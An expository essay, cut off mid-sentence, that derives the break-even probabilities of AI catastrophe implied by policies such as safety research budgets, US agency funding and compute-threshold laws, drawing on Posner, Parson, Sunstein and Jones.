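# The probability judgments implicit in AI policy proposals

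## How a policy implies a probability

Governments can respond to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by funding safety research, restricting chip sales, making developers pay for the damage their systems do, or leaving the matter to companies and the courts. Each option has costs, and whether they are justified depends on how likely the harm is. People who argue about AI policy therefore take positions on that likelihood, though most never give a number. Cost-benefit analysis, which economists use to weigh a measure's costs against its benefits, can be used to work backward from a policy position to the probability it implies.

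Suppose two legislators have to vote on a $10 billion government programme of research into making AI systems safer. Both accept that an AI system might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and both expect the programme to cut the chance of that disaster by a tenth. One votes yes and the other votes no, and neither mentions a probability. The yes vote nevertheless commits the first legislator to a chance of disaster of at least 1%, and the no vote commits the second to a chance of at most 1%. (These figures are illustrations, as are all those below that have no named source.)

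### The break-even probability

The calculation needs five quantities:

- **p**, the baseline risk: the probability that the harm occurs without the policy
- **r**, the risk reduction: the share of the baseline risk that the policy removes
- **L**, the loss: the size of the harm if it occurs
- **C**, the cost of the policy, including any benefits that people forgo because of it
- **S**, the side harm: the expected harm that the policy itself causes, for example by helping a less careful rival

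Without the policy, the expected loss (the loss weighted by its probability) is p × L. The policy lowers the probability from p to p × (1 − r), so the expected loss falls by p × r × L. That fall is the policy's expected benefit. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities will adopt the policy if

p × r × L > C + S

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the probability at which benefit and cost are equal, the break-even probability:

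p* = (C + S) / (r × L)

For the legislators, S is zero and r × L is a tenth of $10 trillion, or $1 trillion. Dividing the programme's $10 billion price by $1 trillion gives 1%. As a check, the expected loss at a 1% risk is $100 billion, and the programme removes a tenth of that, or $10 billion, which equals its price.

It would be natural to say that the programme "has" a break-even probability of 1%, but that is wrong. Keep the programme and its $10 billion price fixed, and let opinions about r and L vary:

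| Share of risk removed (r) | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The break-even probability depends on the whole set of assumptions. In one corner of the table, the programme is worth its cost only if disaster is certain, while in the opposite corner a probability of 1 in 5,000 is enough. With a loss of $1 trillion and a reduction of half a percent, the formula gives 200%, so no belief about the risk could justify the spending.

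Side harm can change the break-even probability just as much. Suppose the research helps a careless rival build dangerous systems, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of the same $10 trillion disaster. S is then $40 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5%. If the policy adds as much risk as it removes, it has no break-even probability, and a person can oppose it while thinking disaster very likely.

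The probability also has to cover the same period as the cost. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, the US judge and legal scholar Posner (2008) cites an engineers' estimate that the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005 had a probability of 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over thirty years. Comparing an annual probability with the cost of a thirty-year programme, or a thirty-year probability with an annual cost, therefore produces an error of a factor of about thirty.

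### What a vote reveals

A vote shows only which side of p* a person is on. The legislator who votes yes may put the risk at 1.1% or at 60%, and the vote would look the same. What follows from the vote is an implied bound: a consistent supporter has a p at or above p*, and a consistent opponent has a p at or below it, provided that they accept the other inputs. Several positions taken together can narrow the range. Someone who backs a programme that breaks even at 1% and rejects another, aimed at the same harm, that breaks even at 5% should have a p somewhere between the two. (People also vote from loyalty, interest or principle, so a bound on what a consistent person would believe need not describe what a given voter does believe.)

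The proviso about the other inputs matters because a supporter and an opponent may agree about p. Suppose both legislators put the risk at 2%, but the second expects the research to remove only 2% of it instead of 10%. For the second legislator, the programme breaks even at a risk of 5%, so a no vote is consistent with a 2% risk. Evidence that safety research works could change this vote at once, while evidence that AI is dangerous would first have to more than double the legislator's risk estimate. The crux, meaning the question whose answer would change someone's position, is r. In other disputes it is C, S or the value that each side places on the lives at stake. The crux is C, for example, when one side thinks a restriction would delay valuable medicines and the other expects to lose very little.

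Public argument about AI is often about when a given capability will arrive, and people can also easily mistake a forecast of arrival for a forecast of harm. In the simplest case, where only the new capability can cause the harm, p is the probability that it arrives within the period multiplied by the probability that it then does the harm. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) by 2030 and a 1% chance that it would then cause the disaster. Another gives it a 20% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance of disaster. The first person expects the technology much sooner but has a p of 0.8% and should vote against the legislators' programme, while the second has a p of 2% and should vote for it. Arrival dates also affect r, because a research programme that needs ten years to produce results removes no risk from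 a system that arrives in three. An early date can therefore both raise p and lower r.

### The value of a statistical life

L and C have to be in the same unit to be compared, and for most disasters that means putting deaths into money. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life, the sum they use to value small reductions in the risk of death. It is calculated by dividing the price people charge to bear a risk by the size of the risk, as Stone (2005) explains in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). If workers want an extra $7,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, a thousand of them together receive $7 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Posner used that figure, the mean estimate from a range of $4 million to $9 million. Today $10 million is a convenient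 round figure for the United States, and the economist Charles Jones has used a value of about that size to estimate how much to spend on AI risk. At $10 million each, a million deaths equal the legislators' $10 trillion loss.

The figure comes from small risks, and the payment people demand rises faster than the risk. If it rose in proportion, a person who wants $7,000 for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death would play Russian roulette, with its 1-in-6 risk, for a little under $1.2 million. Stone notes that most people would insist on much more. The figure therefore understates the loss for anyone who thinks AI has a large chance of killing them. It also comes from rich countries. Such values tend to rise with income, so applying the American figure to the whole world probably overstates the loss as it is usually calculated.

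Even so, eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, and against a loss of that size the legislators' programme would break even at a probability of about 1 in 800,000. Almost any risk that a person admits to is higher than that, so the debate is then about r, C and S. The result also doesn't depend on counting people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on the far future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters.

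The method also works in reverse, by holding the risk fixed and calculating the value of life that a regulation implies. Stone reports Posner's finding that US government decisions implied values from $100,000 per death, for accidents with unvented space heaters, to $92 billion per death, for two herbicides in drinking water. It is hard to believe that any official thought one kind of death almost a million times worse than the other. Posner attributed the differences to politics, poor information and the psychology of dread, so an implied figure can be a poor guide to anyone's opinion even when the arithmetic is correct.

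### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Posner's book considered four catastrophes: an asteroid impact, a particle accelerator accident that would destroy the Earth, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He also mentioned superintelligent machines, but set them aside because he thought they needed decades of further science. Since the probability of most such events is unknown, he worked backwards from spending to probability, a method he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". As Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, the method divides what society spends each year to avoid a risk by the loss if the event happened. The result is the annual probability that the spending implies. If it is far below the best estimate of the true probability, society should spend more.

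The method works best for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. Posner put spending on the asteroid threat at about $4 million a year. A strike by an object two kilometres across might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at the $2 million a life he assumed for the calculation. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 800 million a year. The estimated probability of such a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year, more than three thousand times higher. Posner concluded that governments should spend more on the threat, and Parson finds this persuasive.

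In the notation above, Posner's ratio is C / L, which is the break-even probability if S is zero and r is 100%, meaning that the money removes the whole risk. This assumption hardly affects the comparison for asteroids, because $4 million a year would break even at the estimated probability even if it removed only one three-thousandth of the risk. The margin is smaller for other risks. Parson points out that the right amount to spend on a risk is zero if nothing can reduce it, however terrible the event, and may be far below the expected loss if the risk is very cheap to eliminate.

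Parson's main technical objection is that the method compares all current spending with the whole risk, when it should compare the next dollar spent with the additional safety it buys. He traces the ambiguity between total and marginal amounts to the "Hand rule" in American negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this rule, an injurer is liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, but Hand left it unclear whether he meant total or marginal amounts.

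Parson shows the size of the error with a simple model. Suppose spending E reduces the probability P of a fixed loss L according to P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how strongly the risk responds to money, so that spending 1% more lowers the probability by about a%. The best level of spending minimizes E + P × L, and at that level Posner's ratio, E / L, equals a × P. The ratio therefore matches the true probability only if a is 1. If a is 0.1, a government that believed the risk to be 1% and spent the optimal amount would show a ratio of 0.1%, and an observer using Posner's method would infer that it put the risk at only 0.1%. Low spending may mean that a government thinks the risk is small, or that it thinks spending would do little to reduce it.

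The inputs are also easy to get wrong, even though the formula is simple. For climate change, Posner compared about $2 billion of annual US spending with a loss of $67 trillion. Parson found an arithmetic error that had turned an implied probability of 1 in 39,000 a year into 1 in 388,000. He then added $3 billion of spending on technology that Posner had left out, placed the catastrophe a few decades in the future, and arrived at about 1 in 10,000. That is within the range of expert opinion, so present spending "might be about right". Together, the corrections raised the implied probability almost fortyfold without any change in views about the climate.

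Posner's treatment of the Brookhaven particle collider in New York is closer to the case of a ban, since what is mainly lost by closing a laboratory is the science it would have done. Stone reports that Posner estimated the collider's benefits over ten years at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, so closing it before construction would have meant forgoing a net benefit of $400 million. Posner assumed a 1-in-10-million annual chance that the machine would destroy the Earth and valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which made the expected loss $500 million, more than the net benefit. These figures imply a break-even probability of about 1 in 12.5 million a year.

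That answer depends heavily on Posner's odd assumption that the value of a life should be cut to $50,000 for risks of death below one in a million. Parson rejects each of Posner's reasons and notes that a conventional value would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger. At 40 times, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 500 million a year, the same upper bound that a safety team at the European laboratory CERN had calculated for the accident. A supporter and an opponent of the collider could both have accepted CERN's bound and differed only over the value of a life. Parson doubts that such calculations could settle the matter, because doubling or halving a few uncertain numbers reverses the result. He thinks the real dispute is about what risks a society should accept for the sake of knowledge.

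For bioterrorism, annual US spending of $2 billion against a loss of $1 quadrillion implies a probability of two in a million a year, while Parson would guess somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. So the country should do more, but the ratio doesn't show what. The serious options are police powers, security rules for laboratories and limits on publishing research, and little of their cost appears in any budget. The same is true of much AI policy. If C counts only public money, a restrictive policy will look nearly free, and its break-even probability will look far too low.

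### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US agencies had a version of the same technique, called break-even analysis, before Posner's book appeared. Quantitative cost-benefit analysis has been part of American rule-making for about forty years, as Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) recounts, but economists still cannot quantify some of the most important benefits. In those cases the president and the president's appointees make the final judgment, and break-even analysis is one way for analysts to help them.

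The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued the instructions in Circular A-4 in 2003. When important benefits are hard to quantify, agencies should work out how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. OMB replaced the circular in November 2023, but the White House (2025), in an executive order of 31 January, directed it to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, confirms the return to the 2003 version.

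Switching from one version of the circular to the other can by itself change a break-even probability, because the versions use different discount rates, the annual percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. Cordes gives the default rate as 7% in the 2003 circular and 1.7% in the 2023 draft. If the disaster that the legislators' programme addresses is thirty years away, a 1.7% discount rate makes the $10 trillion loss worth about $6 trillion today, and the break-even probability is also 1.7%. At a 7% rate, the loss is worth $1.3 trillion today and the break-even probability rises to 7.6%. The 2003 circular also focuses the analysis on citizens and residents of the United States and has agencies report effects abroad separately, which makes L smaller for any global disaster. An official who follows these rules can therefore require a much higher probability than a private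 citizen who gives foreigners and future generations the same weight as Americans alive today.

Sunstein (2015), a former official who oversaw the use of break-even analysis, gives its fullest defence in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He calls it a "port in a storm" for regulators who know what a rule costs but not what it will achieve. His real-world example is a 2012 Justice Department rule against prison rape, which cost about $500 million a year. The department could not predict how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it could estimate the harm of each, from a survey of what people would pay to prevent one (about $310,000) and from court awards (about $480,000 for an adult victim and $670,000 for a juvenile). It concluded that the rule would break even if it prevented 1,671 of an estimated 260,000 rapes a year, or about 0.6%. An official who doubts that the rule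 would prevent that many then has a specific claim to dispute.

In the prison case the baseline was an estimated annual count, and the unknown quantity was r. Rules against rare disasters lack such a count. Sunstein imagines a financial regulation that costs $2 billion and is meant to avert a meltdown costing at least $150 billion. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 75, or about 1.3 percentage points. That figure is p × r, the chance of a meltdown multiplied by the share of that risk the rule removes. If the chance of a meltdown is 40%, the rule needs to remove only a thirtieth of the risk to break even, but at 2% it needs to remove two-thirds. If the same $2 billion could avert a loss of at most $20 billion, the rule would need a 1-in-10 chance of averting it, and would fail the test if nobody could credibly claim that chance.

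Critics such as the legal scholar John Coates reply that for some regulations the ranges are so wide that any such comparison claims knowledge nobody has. Sunstein grants that this may sometimes be true, and defends the method largely by pointing to the weakness of the alternatives. Refusing to act until the benefits are proven treats missing evidence as evidence of safety. Acting against every possible danger is self-defeating, because precautions create dangers of their own (S in the formula). Guarding against the worst case can justify an endless series of expensive measures that each contribute very little, and relying on "professional judgment" may hide a political preference. Where even break-even analysis fails, he wants regulators to state the assumptions under which their rule would be justified. AI policies can meet this modest standard, though few could meet the one the prison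 rule met, because there is no annual count of AI catastrophes to start from.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Physicians derived the same formula by considering when to give a treatment that helps the sick and harms the healthy to a patient who might have a disease. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p exceeds the treatment threshold, H / (H + B). If a drug's benefit to a sick patient is nine times its harm to a healthy one, the doctor should give it whenever the chance of disease is above 10%.

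The medical formula is the break-even rule with the costs arranged differently. A policy costs C + S whether or not the disaster would have happened, so H = C + S and B = r × L − (C + S). Substituting these into the medical formula gives (C + S) / (r × L).

In "The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making" (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. For the drug just described and a harmless test that is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, the thresholds are about 1% and 50%. A doctor who withholds the drug and orders the test may therefore put the chance of disease anywhere between about 1% and 50%, not necessarily below 10%. Similarly, a legislator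 who votes against the $10 billion programme but for a cheap study of the danger may put its probability well above 1%.

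## Public spending on AI safety

The probability judgment behind a policy is easiest to infer when the policy is spending, because the cost appears in a budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead started from a probability that AI kills everyone and calculated what share of its income the United States should spend to lower that probability.

### From Covid-19 to 5% of GDP

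Jones begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans and more than 7 million people worldwide, a mortality rate of about 0.3%. To limit the deaths, Americans cut back economic activity, which lowered GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

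The comparison with Covid assumes that the response removed enough of the risk of death to justify its cost. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 4% of it is $3,400. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000. By the break-even formula, the response therefore broke even if it removed about 11% of the risk. (The 0.3% counts only the deaths that happened despite the precautions, so the baseline risk was higher and the required share lower.) Jones doesn't want to rely on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and nothing suggests that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

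Jones next relies only on the value of a statistical life. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. People can spread the payment out because the benefit lasts for the rest of their lives. If the danger falls within the next two decades, the payment comes to $5,000 a year, and he concludes that spending about 5% of GDP annually "could be justified". For the United States, that is about $1.4 trillion a year.

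This figure is more an upper limit on spending than a proposed budget. Spending 5% of GDP for twenty years costs each person $85,000, so if the risk is 1%, the spending breaks even only if it removes 85% of that risk. If it removes only 10%, the risk must be 8.5% for the spending to break even. Jones also says that the answer depends on how well the spending works, and he built a model that accounts for this.

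### How the model treats effectiveness

In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety. After T years a single catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen, and its probability is lower the more people have spent. The best budget is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly the dollar of consumption it displaces. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

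s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of average consumption. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million gives a V of about 180. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an η of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which Jones takes as a rough lower bound on the share of GDP to spend. The condition is essentially Parson's, with η in place of his a.

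The full version needs an explicit link between money and risk. Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything (the p of the break-even formula) and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The parameter α measures effectiveness. Since nobody has an intuition about α, Jones sets it by way of a question: if the country spent a whole year's GDP on safety, what fraction of the removable risk would disappear? He calls that fraction ξ. His baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable, with a year's GDP eliminating half of the removable part, and ten years until the danger arrives.

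With these inputs, the published optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year at the current size of the US economy. This totals 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable half of the risk, leaving a risk of 0.67%. In the break-even formula, r is therefore one-third.

The optimal budget rises with the risk, from 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 0.5% to 23.2% for a risk of 2%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the optimal budget falls to 7.2%, because the money achieves less. If it would remove 80%, the optimal budget also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is needed. A person who wants a small safety budget may therefore think either that the research hardly works or that it works very well.

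Jones also gives a test for when the best budget is zero. Let W be what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. In the baseline W is 0.6, because the remaining life of someone ten years older is worth about 120 years of consumption, and half of a 1% risk is removable. Spending nothing is best if

ξ × T × W < 1

The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It drops to 0.6 if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is one-fifth as large, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

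To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13%. In the January draft, Jones described spending at least 1% of GDP as "optimal" in most of the scenarios. In the March version, he says only that it "can be justified".

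### Counting every year's cost

A calculation without the model shows that even the softer wording is too strong for a 1% risk. Paying 15.8% of $56,000 each year for ten years costs a person about $88,000. This lowers the person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The supposedly optimal budget therefore costs more than twice the value of its benefit.

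The discrepancy comes from the T in the test. Ten years of spending removes roughly ten times as much risk as one year of spending, but it also costs ten times as much, so T should cancel. Jones's equations count ten years of benefits and one year of cost. Without T, the baseline product is 0.3, and the best budget at a 1% risk is zero. (The test is an approximation. In the exact version, spending starts to pay when −ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 120 exceeds 1, which in the baseline happens at a risk of about 2.4%.)

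The table compares the published results with the risk at which any spending becomes worthwhile when the costs from every year are counted. The right-hand column follows from Jones's parameters but does not appear in the paper.

| Assumption | Published optimum at a 1% risk (share of GDP a year) | Risk at which spending starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
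| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 1.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.8% |

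With a ten-year horizon, the correction multiplies each probability by ten. The published budget of 8.3% of GDP then corresponds to a risk of 5%, and the 15.8% budget to a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was also 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey did not limit the risk to the next decade. Someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% over the next decade still arrives at a budget larger than most countries' defence spending.

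For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the answer now depends on r. Jones's baseline is very pessimistic about early spending, implying that the first $10 billion removes about one part in 8,000 of the risk. The two legislators expected their $10 billion programme to remove a tenth of it. The true figure may well lie between the two, because the first funders of a small, young field can choose the most promising projects. If the early billions reduce the risk a lot and the later ones very little, the best budget at a 1% risk is positive but far below 1% of GDP.

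### Present and future lives

Apart from the table's last row, the figures so far include only people already born. Longtermists, who think the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would keep an enormous number of people from ever existing. Shulman and Thornley instead centre their case on the deaths of people alive now. A measure that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 saves 340,000 statistical lives, worth $3.4 trillion. A government that applied its usual value of life would pay any smaller sum for that measure, and could defend the decision to taxpayers who feel no duty to future generations.

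Counting future people matters less to the case for spending when the spending works well. Jones's modest version of altruism adds one future population as large as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the average American's remaining life. That triples V and lowers the probability at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4% to 0.8%. If the probability is between those two figures, spending is worthwhile only if future people count. But if $10 billion removes a tenth of the risk, the programme breaks even at about 1 in 34,000 on American lives alone, so counting future people would change hardly anyone's vote. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion therefore depends on having fairly cheap measures that work, as well as on a high value of life.

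### Disasters short of extinction

Most AI accidents will kill nobody, and a safety budget can also pay for itself by preventing those. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger considered accidents of every severity in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 report for the research organisation RAND. They used the break-even approach to examine what must be true for the benefits of preventing AI disasters, limiting their damage or responding to them to justify the cost. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) says they based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more.

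What a supporter of a safety programme has to believe depends on the size of the incidents it is meant to prevent. A $10 billion programme breaks even if it prevents a thousand accidents that cost $10 million each, or ten that cost $1 billion each. It also breaks even if it lowers the probability of a single $100 billion disaster by 10 percentage points, or the probability of every American dying by 3 in a million.

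Evidence may settle the matter for the smaller accidents. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular feature of economic life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however good their safety devices are. If Jackson is right, governments will have an annual count to work from, as the Justice Department had for its prison rule, and can check whether the number falls. A legislator who thinks extinction is impossible could still vote for the programme to reduce these incidents.

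Measures that limit damage or speed up the response fit the same formula. If emergency planning leaves the probability of a disaster unchanged but halves the loss, the expected loss falls by half, just as if the probability had halved. Unlike prevention, planning is worthless against a disaster that leaves nobody to carry out the plan, so its value lies in disasters of intermediate severity. Some preparations also work whatever the cause. Extra hospital capacity helps in any epidemic, so its supporters can count the probability of natural outbreaks too, and need to assume very little about the risk from AI.

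### What the American budget implies

The main US government body for testing AI models is a division of the Commerce Department, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If its budget is $15 million a year and a life is valued at $10 million, the centre pays for itself by preventing an average of 1.5 deaths a year. Across 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's annual risk of death by about 4 in a billion.

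That figure is p × r, so the probability it implies depends on what the centre achieves:

| Share of the risk the centre removes (r) | Break-even probability of everyone's death, per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 230,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 2,300 |

Jones's baseline of 1% over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone who accepts it should support the centre even if it removes only 1/230,000 of that risk. Enlarging the centre is almost as easy to justify. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) recommends that Congress give it at least $84 million a year. Parson's point about marginal amounts means the comparison should use only the additional $69 million. That increase would break even by lowering the annual risk by a further 20 in a billion, or about seven lives a year.

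This shows that the centre's cost can't be the deciding issue for anyone who takes the risk at all seriously. It doesn't imply that Congress puts the risk at 4 in a billion, since a legislator whose p × r is a million times higher would vote for the same $15 million. The small budget also doesn't show that legislators think the danger is small, for the reason Parson gave.

The vote is also a poor measure of legislators' opinions, because it covers much more than the centre. The centre is funded through the Commerce Department, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for everything in the bill, from weather satellites to law enforcement. The centre's $15 million would be about 0.02% of that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*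 (2026) describes a separate bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Support for that bill is a more direct sign of opinion, though a legislator might simply want common technical standards for American companies.

Nobody's opinion about AI is precise to a few parts in a billion. No study could detect an effect of that size, and an equally small harm would cancel it. If a favourable test result made a company slightly too confident in a dangerous model, S could easily exceed the $15 million. By this calculation, the centre's value depends on whether it does more good than harm.

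ABC News (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the centre has no permanent leader, that it has stopped publishing its research, and that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Withholding the research would lower r because other researchers can't build on tests they never see. Reporting to the White House may also lower r by making it easier for officials close to the president to bury an unwelcome result.

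### If the money does nothing, or does harm

The most serious objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows r. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, write that the effectiveness of measures against such harms "remains uncertain". To find the most promising measures, they consulted 24 American experts in a Delphi study, which collects expert judgments over several rounds and so provides informed opinion about r rather than a measurement of it.

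One reply is to solve the formula for r instead of p. If the risk is 1% and only American lives count, a $10 billion programme breaks even when it removes 1 part in 3,400 of the risk. An opponent who accepts the 1% must think the average effect is smaller than that. Uncertainty about the effect doesn't make its average zero. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of removing a tenth of the risk, with no effect otherwise, gives an average r of 0.1%, about three times the break-even value.

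The same reasoning also applies to harm. A 1-in-100 chance that the programme increases the risk by a tenth would exactly cancel the benefit. A supporter therefore needs a reason to think that the good outcomes are more likely or larger than the bad ones. Safety spending could plausibly backfire in at least two ways.

One objection to public spending on AI safety is that it may speed up AI itself. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and so more profitable to build. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller. These are reductions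 of about a third and just over two-fifths. They follow from assumptions about how quickly safety research progresses, so they are not evidence that it progresses that quickly. But Gan also found that committing the resources before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, except in the case the objection describes, where the safety work also advances capability.

Public money may also replace private effort, which would leave r close to zero. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research for the US government. Its spending increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is some evidence that public spending on AI safety would not displace private spending. But patents measure how much an industry invents, so an AI programme with the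 same effect might produce more powerful systems as well as safer ones.

A better reply is to spend in stages. Suppose a $10 billion programme is equally likely to remove 0.1% of a 1% risk or to add the same amount. Counting only American lives, the gain or loss is $34 billion. Committing the whole sum at once has an expected loss of $10 billion, because the possible gain and loss cancel, leaving only the cost. Suppose instead that a $100 million pilot would reveal which kind of programme it is. Half the time the government would go ahead and gain $24 billion, and otherwise it would stop, so the pilot is worth nearly $12 billion on average. Real pilots are less informative than this one, and a government can't withdraw a dangerous result once researchers have published it. Still, a legislator who puts the risk at 1% can vote against the programme and for the pilot without being inconsistent.

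Funders can also choose work that is unlikely to make AI more capable. Emergency planning and stronger laboratory security qualify more clearly than research into how models learn. Two people with the same p may want very different safety budgets if one expects most of the money to go to planning and security and the other expects it to go to research that companies will use to build stronger models.

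## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model or its developer has legal duties. Several governments have used these thresholds to decide which models to regulate. Regulating a model implies a view of how likely such models are to be dangerous.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Developers can estimate the total before training starts by multiplying the number of a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, applied this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed count.

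Like a medical screening test, a compute threshold uses an easy measurement to select models for closer examination. It can select harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

### What the laws require

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
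| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for large companies | Publish transparency reports and a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for large companies | Publish safety protocols, follow the state financial regulator's rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission's (2025) guidelines describe as a risk specific to the most advanced models. A developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it considers the model equally capable (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of 27 July 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU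 can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

California's law requires less. Its compute count includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and no developer needs permission to release a model. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought New York's law close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

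### The break-even share of dangerous models

Call a model dangerous if it would do serious harm unless someone intervened. Whether a law should cover a model then depends on three quantities:

- **q**, the chance that a model above the line is dangerous
- **K**, the cost of compliance for a harmless model
- **B**, the harm that the duties avert if the model is dangerous, net of the cost of compliance

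The doctors' treatment threshold applies here too, with the cost of compliance in place of the harm that a drug does to a healthy patient. Covering a model is worthwhile if q × B exceeds (1 − q) × K, so the break-even share of dangerous models is
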